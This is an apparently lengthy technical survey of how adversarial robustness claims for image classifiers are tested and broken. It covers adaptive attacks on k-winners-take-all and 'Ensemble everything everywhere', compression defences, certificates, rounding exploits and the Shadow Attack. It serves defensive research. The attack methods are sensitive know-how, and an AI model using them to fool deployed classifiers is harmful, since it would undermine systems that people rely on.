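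Neither EOT nor BPDA works directly on k-winners-take-all, a defence by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. The defence has no randomness for EOT to average over. BPDA would need a smooth approximation of the selection step, and Tramèr and colleagues left finding one as an exercise for the reader. Xiao and colleagues claimed 13.1% accuracy for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, under attacks of 20 to 40 steps. They also tried transferring examples from an independently trained copy, which they called the strongest black-box attack, although it usually isn't.

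The loss of such a network jumps between nearly flat steps, and the gradient doesn't show whether the next jump goes up or down. Comparing the loss a little way ahead with the loss a little way behind does. An attacker can do this in all directions together by adding random noise $\delta_j$ with standard deviation σ and comparing pairs of opposite points:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j\left[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\right]$$

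This is the usual form of the estimate. Tramèr and colleagues describe a black-box attack that estimates gradients from such differences, but their printed formula averages the network's gradients at the noisy points. Using differences fits their explanation better, because averaging the slopes of flat steps would miss the jumps between them.

The attack used 20,000 noisy points with σ = 8/255 for each estimate and repeated the estimate for 100 steps, or about two million points per image. Accuracy fell to zero for the first network and to 0.16% for the second. Adversarial training alone keeps accuracy far higher, so adding k-winners-take-all had made the network less robust.

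### How "Ensemble everything everywhere" works

A more recent case shows the whole process, including a serious mistake by the evaluators. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a three-part defence that needed no adversarial training and seemed to match or beat the best entries on RobustBench.

The first part makes four copies of each 32 × 32 image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It enlarges them to the same size and stacks them, so the network receives 12 values at each position instead of three. It also adds random noise to the copies, shifts them by up to three pixels and slightly changes their contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

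The second part uses predictions from inside the network. They fine-tuned a ResNet152 and attached a simple linear classifier to each intermediate layer. When they attacked the network's final output, the predictions from most earlier layers hardly changed. For example, if an attack made the final layer output "car" for a photograph of a dog, the classifiers on the middle layers still mostly output "dog".

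The third part, CrossMax, combines these predictions so that a few fooled layers can't decide the result. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest resulting value from all of that class's values. Each class's score is its third-highest value. In this invented example, an attacker has fooled layer D.

| Layer | Dog | Cat | Car | Dog, adjusted | Cat, adjusted | Car, adjusted |
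|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 20 | −18 | −16 | 0 |
| **Combined** | 5 (mean) | 3.5 (mean) | 6 (mean) | 0 (third) | −3 (third) | −5 (third) |

A plain mean would give "car", because the 20 from layer D outweighs everything else. CrossMax gives "dog".

Using the third-highest value as the score also makes the gradient less useful. The score for "car" comes from layer A, so the gradient contains almost no information about how to change layers B and C. Once the attacker raises layer A's value above −3, layer B supplies the third-highest value and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and describe it as a cat-and-mouse situation for the attacker.

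### What the developers claimed

The evaluation used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised classifiers, at ε = 8/255. A combination of three such networks kept 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, while the best RobustBench entries at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%. With some adversarial training added, the combination's accuracy rose to 78.13% and 51.28%.

These comparisons were weaker than they looked. The CIFAR-10 test used 128 images, so 71.88% means 92 correct answers, with a standard error of about four percentage points. The results table lists lower accuracies for the individual attacks inside AutoAttack, down to 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100. The higher figures probably come from running the finished adversarial images through the network again, when the network classified some of them correctly because of new random draws. With the lower CIFAR-100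 figure, the defence would not have beaten the leaderboard.

The more persuasive evidence was visual. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the network without limiting the size of the change, the attack produced recognisable features of the target class. The same attack on an ordinary network usually produces something like noise. They hypothesised that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

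Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, explain why this was convincing. It suggested that attacks could follow the gradient, so the gradient didn't seem to be masked. It also suggested that the network used the same features as people do, which is common in robust networks. But the unlimited attack only shows that gradients are useful over large distances, and a search within 8/255 can still get stuck. A network can also have meaningful-looking gradients without being robust. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences from 2020, had already combined meaningful-looking changes with low robustness.

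### Testing for a masked gradient

Zhang and colleagues retrained the defence from the developers' public code. Their networks had clean accuracy of 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and 64.1% on CIFAR-100, which AutoAttack reduced to 61.8% and 47.9%. The larger combination behind the 72% figure wasn't public, so the fair baseline for their CIFAR-10 attack is 61.8%.

They first plotted the loss around an image along two perpendicular directions, one of which pointed towards an adversarial example. The surface was full of large spikes. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother, but it still had a pronounced local minimum where an attack could get stuck. Averaging over many random draws also removed most of the large spikes but left small ones.

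Next, they used a test by Zimmerman and colleagues that checks the attack instead of the defence. The tester replaces the network's final layer and retrains it so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find one for every image, but the developers' attack did so for only 60% of images. At least some of the measured robustness therefore came from the attack's failures.

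### Rebuilding the attack

Zhang and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 500 steps. This alone did better than AutoAttack, probably because so many steps partly average out the randomness.

They then replaced CrossMax with a plain mean, made adversarial examples for this simplified network, and tested them on the full defence. An attacker with the weights can build this surrogate easily, since only the final combination differs from the target. The examples succeeded more often than those made by attacking the full defence directly. They should mostly have failed if CrossMax made the network robust, so the result indicated that CrossMax had been masking the gradient.

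They then added EOT. Finally, they tried smaller improvements, using up to 400 steps, 100 random draws per step, and Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares logits directly. At those settings, the attack computes 40,000 gradients per image. The table shows robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 after each change.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
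| Adding transfer from the network without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding more draws, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had been testing the defence separately, developed the second attack. They used APGD with the same replacement for CrossMax and 100 random draws per step. Their attack began with a budget of 3ε, reduced it to 2ε and finished within ε. The larger early budget gave it more room to find a good direction. The attack reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. The two groups got similar results, which makes a mistake in either attack less likely.

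The final figures come from only 100 images, so the true CIFAR-10 accuracy under this attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. Even the top of that range is too low to support the original claim. Zhang and colleagues used only existing techniques, all of which had been available to the developers.

### The evaluators' own mistake

An earlier version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported that accuracy fell almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its own limit on how much it could change the image. It ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round could change the previous round's result, rather than the original image, by up to 8/255. The total change reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after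 20.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected their paper. They now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program that contains none of the attack's code. The program must confirm that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, then run the real defence on the saved images. Anyone who reads that a defence has failed should look for this check, just as they would look for an adaptive attack when a paper claims robustness.

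Fort still disputes how weak the defence is. He reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger network that uses all 54 layers, with the attack correctly limited to 8/255. Zhang and colleagues say the stronger models and their training code weren't public, which made the figure hard to check. Even if the figure is right, it is less than half the 48% in the original paper.

Fort also questions whether some of the successful attacks should count. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people chose the same wrong class as the network, "road" for a house and "mountain" for a sea. If an altered image really looks like another class, the budget is too large to assume that the true class stays the same, and robust accuracy is underestimated. However, two selected images and a restricted choice of answers can't show how often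 this happens. Zhang and colleagues examined their own adversarial examples and found that some, but not all, of the changes looked meaningful.

### Compression with realistic detail

Räber and colleagues tested a kind of defence that was harder to attack. A lossy image codec reduces an image to a short code, then rebuilds the image without some of its detail, which may remove part of the adversarial change. Newer codecs use neural networks for both steps. Some also fill in plausible detail, so leaves still have a leaf-like texture even if the codec has discarded the original pattern. Räber and colleagues call this property realism and define it by how closely the rebuilt images as a group match the statistics of natural images.

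One of their codecs, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, so they could compare low and high realism within one model. They placed each codec in front of an ImageNet ResNet50 and gave the attacker the weights of both. The codecs aren't random, so the attacks didn't need EOT. The attacks used the codec's true gradients, BPDA with the identity, BPDA with a network trained to imitate the codec, or gradients from CRDR at a different realism setting. The next table gives accuracy after 10 steps at ε = 8/255.

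| Codec | Clean | True gradients | BPDA, identity | BPDA, imitation | Borrowed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% | – |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 8.60% | 33.58% | 12.12% | 8.60% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% | 21.18% |

Hyperprior, a codec without enhanced realism, is a clear case of gradient masking. An attack with its true gradients did nothing, but BPDA broke it almost completely. When Räber and colleagues replaced the codec's gradient with random numbers and ran 400 steps, accuracy was about the same as with the true gradient. But CRDR's true gradients were more effective than either form of BPDA, which suggests that they contained useful information.

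Ten steps are far too few, though. Räber and colleagues also ran the attack with true gradients for longer on 5,000 images, with these results for CRDR:

| Steps | Low realism, ε = 4/255 | High realism, ε = 4/255 | Low realism, ε = 8/255 | High realism, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
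| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

At ε = 8/255, the attacker with full access reduced the high-realism version's accuracy to 6.46%, leaving little robustness. At 4/255, the version's accuracy was 19.22%, and each of the last two doublings of the number of steps lowered it by less than a percentage point. Higher realism gave higher accuracy at every number of steps. Part of the difference comes from clean accuracy, which is 62.02% with high realism and 46.14% with low realism on these images. But after 400 steps at 4/255, the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy, and the low-realism version only 17%.

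### Robustness or an attack not yet found

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides real robustness and isn't just another form of gradient masking. They found that the loss around attacked images was about equally rough with high and low realism, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.33, so increasing realism doesn't seem to make the gradient worse. However, the standard deviation for the bare classifier was only 0.05. Both versions of the codec make the loss about six times rougher, so attacks may be missing adversarial examples on both.

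They also argue that accuracy at small budgets must be genuine because the same attack succeeds at large ones. That is weak evidence, since even a poor attack can succeed at a large budget.

The reported results omit the strongest combination of the methods tested, a 400-step attack with borrowed gradients. The 400-step runs used only the true gradients, and the tests with borrowed gradients, which reduced accuracy from 23.92% to 21.18%, used 10 steps. In the re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere", much of the drop in accuracy came from making adversarial examples on a slightly different version of the network, and from running the attack for longer with a better loss. Taking the best attack for each image could lower the CRDR figure further.

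Räber and colleagues also found that putting CRDR in front of 11 leading classifiers from RobustBench reduced the accuracy of every one, which is another reason not to rely on this defence. If compression removed adversarial changes without doing much other damage, it should have helped at least some of them.

After 10 attack steps at ε = 4/255, CRDR with ResNet50 kept 35.88% accuracy, compared with 33.20% and 28.04% for two adversarially trained networks. But CRDR lost almost half of its accuracy when the attack continued to 400 steps. Adversarially trained networks usually lose much less from extra steps.

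Realism probably has some effect at small budgets, but the 19.22% is best read as an upper limit. To claim more, a developer would need to report longer adaptive attacks that use several losses, with the results combined image by image.

The same question is harder to answer for diffusion models because they are slow to run. These models can also remove adversarial changes, by rebuilding an image in many small steps. Lee and Kim defeated one such defence by Nie and colleagues and proposed an improved version, but tested it only with the attack that had broken the old one. According to Räber and colleagues, the improved version takes over an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. The forward passes for 400 attack steps on the improved version would therefore take about four hours per image. In a small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues still reduced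 its accuracy to around 20%. They didn't test codecs based on diffusion, which produce the most realistic images. Slow gradients mainly make evaluation take longer, and Athalye and colleagues reject computing time as a form of robustness.

### Refinement while the image is compressed

Learned codecs can also use test-time refinement, which searches for a small correction to each image that makes it easier to compress and to rebuild accurately. Earlier researchers had tested this defence only against an attacker who prepared images for the unrefined codec. Liang and colleagues criticised that test as unrealistic, and in 2026 they tested a faster version of the defence, usually with a single correction step, against attackers who knew about it.

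One attack, BPDA, treated the defence's refinement step as the identity function on the backward pass. A second attack, Unroll, computed the exact gradient through that step. Because the step itself uses a gradient, Unroll needs second derivatives and much more computation.

Most of the tests measured how well the codec rebuilt the image. At ε = 16/255 and 400 steps, the average quality without refinement was 9.90 decibels, a typical error of about 32% of the pixel range. With refinement, it was 24.58 decibels under BPDA and 25.00 under Unroll, a typical error of about 6%. BPDA, which approximates the gradient, reduced quality slightly more than Unroll, which computes it exactly, so the exact gradient may not be the best one for an attacker to use here.

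For classification, the average accuracy at ε = 8/255 rose from 0.4% without the defence to 28.1% with it under BPDA. This attack used only 40 steps, and CRDR's results kept falling well beyond that. Liang and colleagues also designed the faster version, so their test isn't independent.

Liang and colleagues' argument for why refinement works applies mainly to compression. A codec should reproduce whatever image it receives, so the defender has the correct output even if the image is adversarial. With a classifier, they point out, the defender doesn't know the true class. Their classification test avoids part of this difficulty by considering images that the classifier gets right before compression and wrong afterwards. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer doesn't need the classifier to get the uncompressed image right, and could attack the codec and the classifier together. The 28.1%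 figure therefore doesn't measure how the classifier would perform against such a white-box attacker.

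## When a proof can replace testing by attack

Longer attacks kept lowering the accuracy of the compression defences, and nobody can say exactly where the figures would have stopped. Testing by attack can only give an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower limit. For an image $x$, it is a proof that

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| < R$$

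where $R$ is the certified radius. The proof covers every change smaller than $R$, including those that no current attack can find. The weights help an attacker search for an adversarial example, but they are no use if none exists within the budget. The same goes for an attack that someone invents later, since all it can produce is another δ.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and can certify at a stated radius. For a given network, norm and budget, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. Most certifiers are conservative, so they fail to certify some robust images. Exact methods avoid this, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that, as of 2019, none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

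### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. It works with any network $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ outputs the class that $f$ is most likely to choose when every pixel value has random noise with standard deviation σ added to it. The certification procedure has five steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise to each.
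2. Run them through the network and take the most common class as the candidate.
3. Run another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
4. Use the count to calculate a lower bound $p$ on the candidate's true probability.
5. If $p$ is above one half, return the candidate and the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16 in the ℓ2 norm on the 0–1 scale. A change of that size could move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 5 steps out of 255, or 100 of them by about 30 steps.

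The proof works because the attacker's change only shifts the centre of the noise. If the shift is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the altered image are distributed much like those of the original, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst possible network, the one whose vote for the candidate falls fastest as the image changes. They showed that its boundary between the two classes is flat and perpendicular to δ. Even for that network, the candidate's probability after the change is at least

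$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, the candidate's guaranteed share of the vote is 91% for a change of size 0.5, 63% for a change of size 1.0 and 50% at 1.16. Below that size, the candidate always keeps its majority. The formula depends on the network only through $p$, so knowing every weight doesn't help an attacker overturn the vote within this radius, though they may well fool $f$ on a single image without noise.

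### The confidence level and the cost

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the certificate is statistical. Cohen and colleagues used a confidence level of 99.9%, which gives their procedure at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. A test on 10,000 images would produce at most ten wrong certificates on average. These errors come from unlucky noise samples, and a more skilled attacker can't make them more likely unless they can predict the noise and tailor the image to it.

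The number of copies also limits the radius. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius falls slightly, from 1.16 to 1.14. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the bound is about 0.976 and the radius is only 0.99. Even 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of no more than about 1.9 at this noise level.

Certifying one image therefore takes 100,100 evaluations of the network. On a graphics card of the time, that took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. An operator can certify the test images in advance and use a smaller vote after deployment. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can also force abstentions by using a change slightly smaller than $R$ to bring the vote close to a tie, so the operator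 needs a safe way to handle them.

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training the network on noisy images. Newer versions of the method put a diffusion model in front of the network to remove the noise, and the proof still holds because the two together count as $f$. Certification needs no gradients, so the slow gradients that made diffusion defences hard to test don't matter here. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) improved this design by training the classifier on images where the diffusion model had estimated the noise especially badly.

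### Bounding how fast the output can change

The other main route uses a Lipschitz constant instead of noise. This is a number $K$ such that a change of size $\|\delta\|$ in the image changes the network's output by at most $K\|\delta\|$. If a two-class network outputs a score $s(x)$ whose sign decides the class, no change smaller than $|s(x)|/K$ can alter the class.

For the linear stop-sign classifier, $K$ in the ℓ2 norm is the length of the weight vector, 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.554. A stop sign with a score of 0.4 therefore has a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.72. In the ℓ∞ norm, $K$ is the sum of the absolute weights, 30.72, and the radius is about 3.3/255. This is consistent with the earlier result that an attacker with the weights succeeds at 8/255, which is outside the certified radius.

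Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a deep network's layers gives a valid but often useless bound. If each of 30 layers has a constant of 2, the product is about a billion, and the certified radius is practically zero. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of 1.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Between these matrices, the network moves some features to neighbouring positions in the image and takes the absolute values of some numbers. Neither operation can increase the distance between two inputs. Ordinary training steps would stop the matrices from being orthogonal, so *LipNeXt* uses an update that keeps them approximately orthogonal and corrects the remaining error after each pass through the training data.

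The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is then 1. With several classes, the attacker has to close the gap between the top logit and another logit, and a change of size ‖δ‖ can narrow this gap by at most √2 ‖δ‖. A gap of 0.6 therefore gives a certified radius of 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. The certificate is deterministic and, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes, takes only one run of the network to compute.

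A paper with "Lipschitz" in its title may not offer a certificate. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) penalise a network when its output changes too fast at randomly sampled points. The output may still change too fast between those points, so they call their results empirical, not certified.

The next table compares certified accuracy for the two routes. All the radii are in the ℓ2 norm.

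| Classifier | Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 75.2% | 69.6% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
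| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead at this radius. The 64% comes from only 100 images, so it could be off by ten points, but that wouldn't close the gap. On CIFAR-10, the two routes certify similar shares of images at small radii, and LipNeXt has much better clean accuracy. It certifies 81.7% of images at a radius of 0.14 (36/255), but that is a small budget, which lets an attacker change 1,296 of the 3,072 values by one step each.

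### Why certified figures are lower than figures under attack

An ℓ2 certificate covers the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm only if its radius is at least √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is well beyond the radii in the table. A different method, interval bound propagation (IBP), gives the best direct comparison. It goes through the network layer by layer, calculating lower and upper bounds on each unit's value when every pixel value varies by up to ε. If the true class still has the highest score in the worst case, the image is certified.

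Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, list both kinds of accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks trained with IBP and with newer methods for making networks easier to certify:

| Training method | ε (ℓ∞) | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
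| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |

At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in this list is about 35%, while the best RobustBench entry in 2024 kept about 74% under AutoAttack. A better attack might narrow the gap by lowering the 74%. Tighter proofs could hardly raise the 35%, because attacks already reduce the certified networks' accuracy to less than half a point above the certified figure.

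Most of the gap therefore comes from the networks themselves. The bounds are tight only if training keeps the network simple enough, and such a network learns less. The SABR network misclassifies almost half of the unaltered images at the larger budget. Adversarial training doesn't restrict the network this way, but simple bounds on the resulting network are usually too loose to prove much.

Smoothing proofs, by contrast, can understate robustness. The certified radius allows for the worst network that could have produced the same vote, and real networks are usually more robust than that. When Cohen and colleagues attacked certified ImageNet images, they succeeded on 17% of them with changes 1.5 times the radius and on 53% with changes twice the radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of the gap between certified robustness and robustness under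 attack to ignoring the network's own Lipschitz constant. Accounting for it narrows the gap, but the paper presents its adjusted figures as an approximation, not a guarantee.

At ε = 8/255, a proof can replace testing by attack only if the owner can accept a classifier that is wrong about half the time on ordinary images. The loss of accuracy is much easier to accept at ε = 2/255 or an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, provided such a small budget fits the threat model.

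### Changes outside the budget

A certificate doesn't cover larger changes, or changes that are small only in another norm. One network built by Lai and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but its accuracy was 21.0% under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because the attack could make changes up to twelve times the certified radius in the ℓ2 norm. Physical alterations such as stickers also usually exceed these budgets. The owner still has to test against such changes by attack.

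### Errors in the arithmetic

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside the certified radius. They succeeded on up to 15% of attempts against a neural network and on more than half against random linear classifiers. The paper suggests using interval arithmetic to bound the rounding error and reduce the certified radius to match.

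A bug in a certifier can make it certify images that are not robust. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program by Leino and colleagues that rounded the Lipschitz bound of a network with tiny weights down to zero. A bound of zero means the output can never change, so the program certified every image at every radius. The paper's own certifier, whose code has been formally proved correct, gave a small positive bound for the same network.

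Even a correct certifier's proof may not hold for the network that runs in the product, because rounding can change the network's output. In single-precision arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first, and the order can depend on the hardware. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks in which such differences trigger misbehavior in a particular computing environment. Every certifier they tested incorrectly certified these networks as robust. More precise arithmetic in the certifier doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds.

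That attack requires control over the weights, not just a copy of them, so it mainly concerns owners who get their networks from someone else. These results show that a program doesn't automatically inherit a guarantee proved for exact numbers, though they don't refute the theorems themselves. Ordinary attacks are a useful check here, since a successful attack inside a deterministic certificate's radius reveals an error in the implementation.

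### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can obtain a certificate for the wrong class. Their Shadow Attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change. It searches for a δ that makes the classifier confident in a wrong class, with penalties on changes that people would notice:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\left[\,L_{w}(x+\delta) + a\,P_1(\delta) + b\,P_2(\delta) + c\,P_3(\delta)\,\right]$$

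Here $L_w$ is a loss that falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class $w$, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the strength of the penalties. $P_1$ limits the overall change in each colour, $P_2$ penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and $P_3$ penalises changes that differ between red, green and blue. The resulting change resembles soft shading and can look natural even though it is large in the ℓ2 norm.

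Ghiasi and colleagues attacked smoothing by averaging the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong class would win the vote by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. On ImageNet, the altered images had clearly smaller radii than natural ones at the two higher noise levels, though the attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes. The attack also worked on networks trained with a form of IBP for ε = 8/255. The larger networks certified a wrong class for about 33% of the altered images and the right class for about 29% of natural ones.

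These certificates are valid because the classifier assigns the same class to every image within the certified radius of the altered image. The original image lies outside that radius. If the original has a radius of 0.47 and the altered image has a radius of 0.65 for a different class, the two regions can't overlap, so the change must measure at least 1.12. The attack therefore doesn't refute the guarantee for small changes. It also doesn't affect certified accuracy, because testers calculate that from unaltered images whose true classes they know.

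The Shadow Attack shows that a certificate can't be used as evidence that an incoming image is genuine or correctly classified. A system that accepts every image with a large certified radius would accept many of the images this attack produces.

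## Judging how far the claimed figure may fall

Few owners can accept the clean accuracy of a model certified at ε = 8/255, so the robust accuracy claimed to them is usually one measured by running attacks. Better attacks can only lower that figure. How far it falls depends mainly on the type of defence, and past results give a fair idea of what to expect.

### Why a better attack can't raise the figure

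Suppose one tester runs a set of attacks $S$ and another runs a larger set $T$ that includes all of them. The extra attacks can't undo an attack that has already worked. Writing $R_S$ and $R_T$ for the two measured figures,

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\leq\; R_T \;\leq\; R_S \;\leq\; \text{clean accuracy}$$

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes AutoAttack's figures as upper bounds because someone may still discover a stronger attack.

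A weaker attack doesn't raise the robust accuracy figure, because images misclassified under an earlier attack still count as errors. Qin et al. measured 52.81% for their own defence, using a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein later measured 52.84% with AutoAttack, which needs much less computation. The late-2020 leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists 52.81%.

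Published figures sometimes rise, but only because someone corrects a mistake or tests something different. Zhang and colleagues first reported a robust accuracy of almost zero for "Ensemble everything everywhere" and later 10.9%, after fixing an attack that exceeded its budget. A small test sample can also make the figure too high or too low. For a robust accuracy of about 74%, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points with 100 test images and 0.44 with 10,000.

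### First claims and later figures

The next table compares developers' claims for nine CIFAR-10 defences with what Croce and Hein found in 2020. Croce and Hein took the original claims from the defences' papers. The last two columns show robust accuracy under two AutoAttack components that use different losses. The budget is 0.031 for TRADES and k-winners-take-all, and 8/255 for the other defences.

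| Defence | First claim | AutoAttack | Drop (points) | APGD-CE alone | APGD-DLR alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 62.5% | 59.53% | 2.97 | 61.74% | 59.54% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.35 | 55.28% | 53.10% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 | 44.75% | 44.28% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 23.96 | 64.42% | 37.29% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 | 71.40% | 37.54% |
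| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.35% | 29.25 | 59.09% | 33.61% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.50% | 33.90 | 39.99% | 32.34% |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.32% | 0.28% | 32.04 | 8.16% | 1.13% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 0.26% | 15.24 | 2.06% | 0.53% |

The original paper by Mądry and colleagues reports 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, not 47.04%. The two figures probably come from slightly different networks, since the clean accuracies also differ (87.3% and 87.14%).

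Croce and Hein tested 28 deterministic CIFAR-10 networks at about this budget, and the drops fell into two groups. Eighteen networks were within 6 points of the developers' figure, with a median drop of about 3. The other ten lost between 11.5 and 40 points, with a median of about 30. An average over all 28 would describe neither group, so a reader has to judge which group a new defence is likely to join. Randomised defences did worse as a class, and seven of the nine results that Croce and Hein checked fell by more than 10 points.

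Adversarial training against a strong attack such as PGD usually puts a network in the first group. The weaknesses that remain after training are hard for PGD and similar attacks to exploit. The gradient also remains useful to an attacker, so the developers' own test is already close to the limit of current methods, and a better attack lowers the claimed accuracy by only a few points.

Many other defences rely on gradient masking, so the accuracy first claimed for them mostly reflects how poorly the attack worked. Once someone fixes the attack, accuracy can fall to that of an undefended network.

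Adversarial training doesn't guarantee a small drop from the claimed figure. A network trained against a weak attack can learn to make that attack fail without becoming robust to others, as happened with thermometer encoding. Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training are all forms of adversarial training, and each lost more than 20 points.

A large gap between the last two columns of the table is a better warning sign. The two attacks' results differ by at most about 2 points for the three defences that held up, but by 25 to 34 points for the three that lost more than 20 points despite adversarial training. The developers' claims for those last three are within 4 points of the APGD-CE figure, which suggests that they relied on the cross-entropy loss. Anyone judging a claim can ask for results under both losses. Close results are weaker evidence, because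 both attacks use gradients and both overestimated the robustness of k-winners-take-all.

### The best current figure

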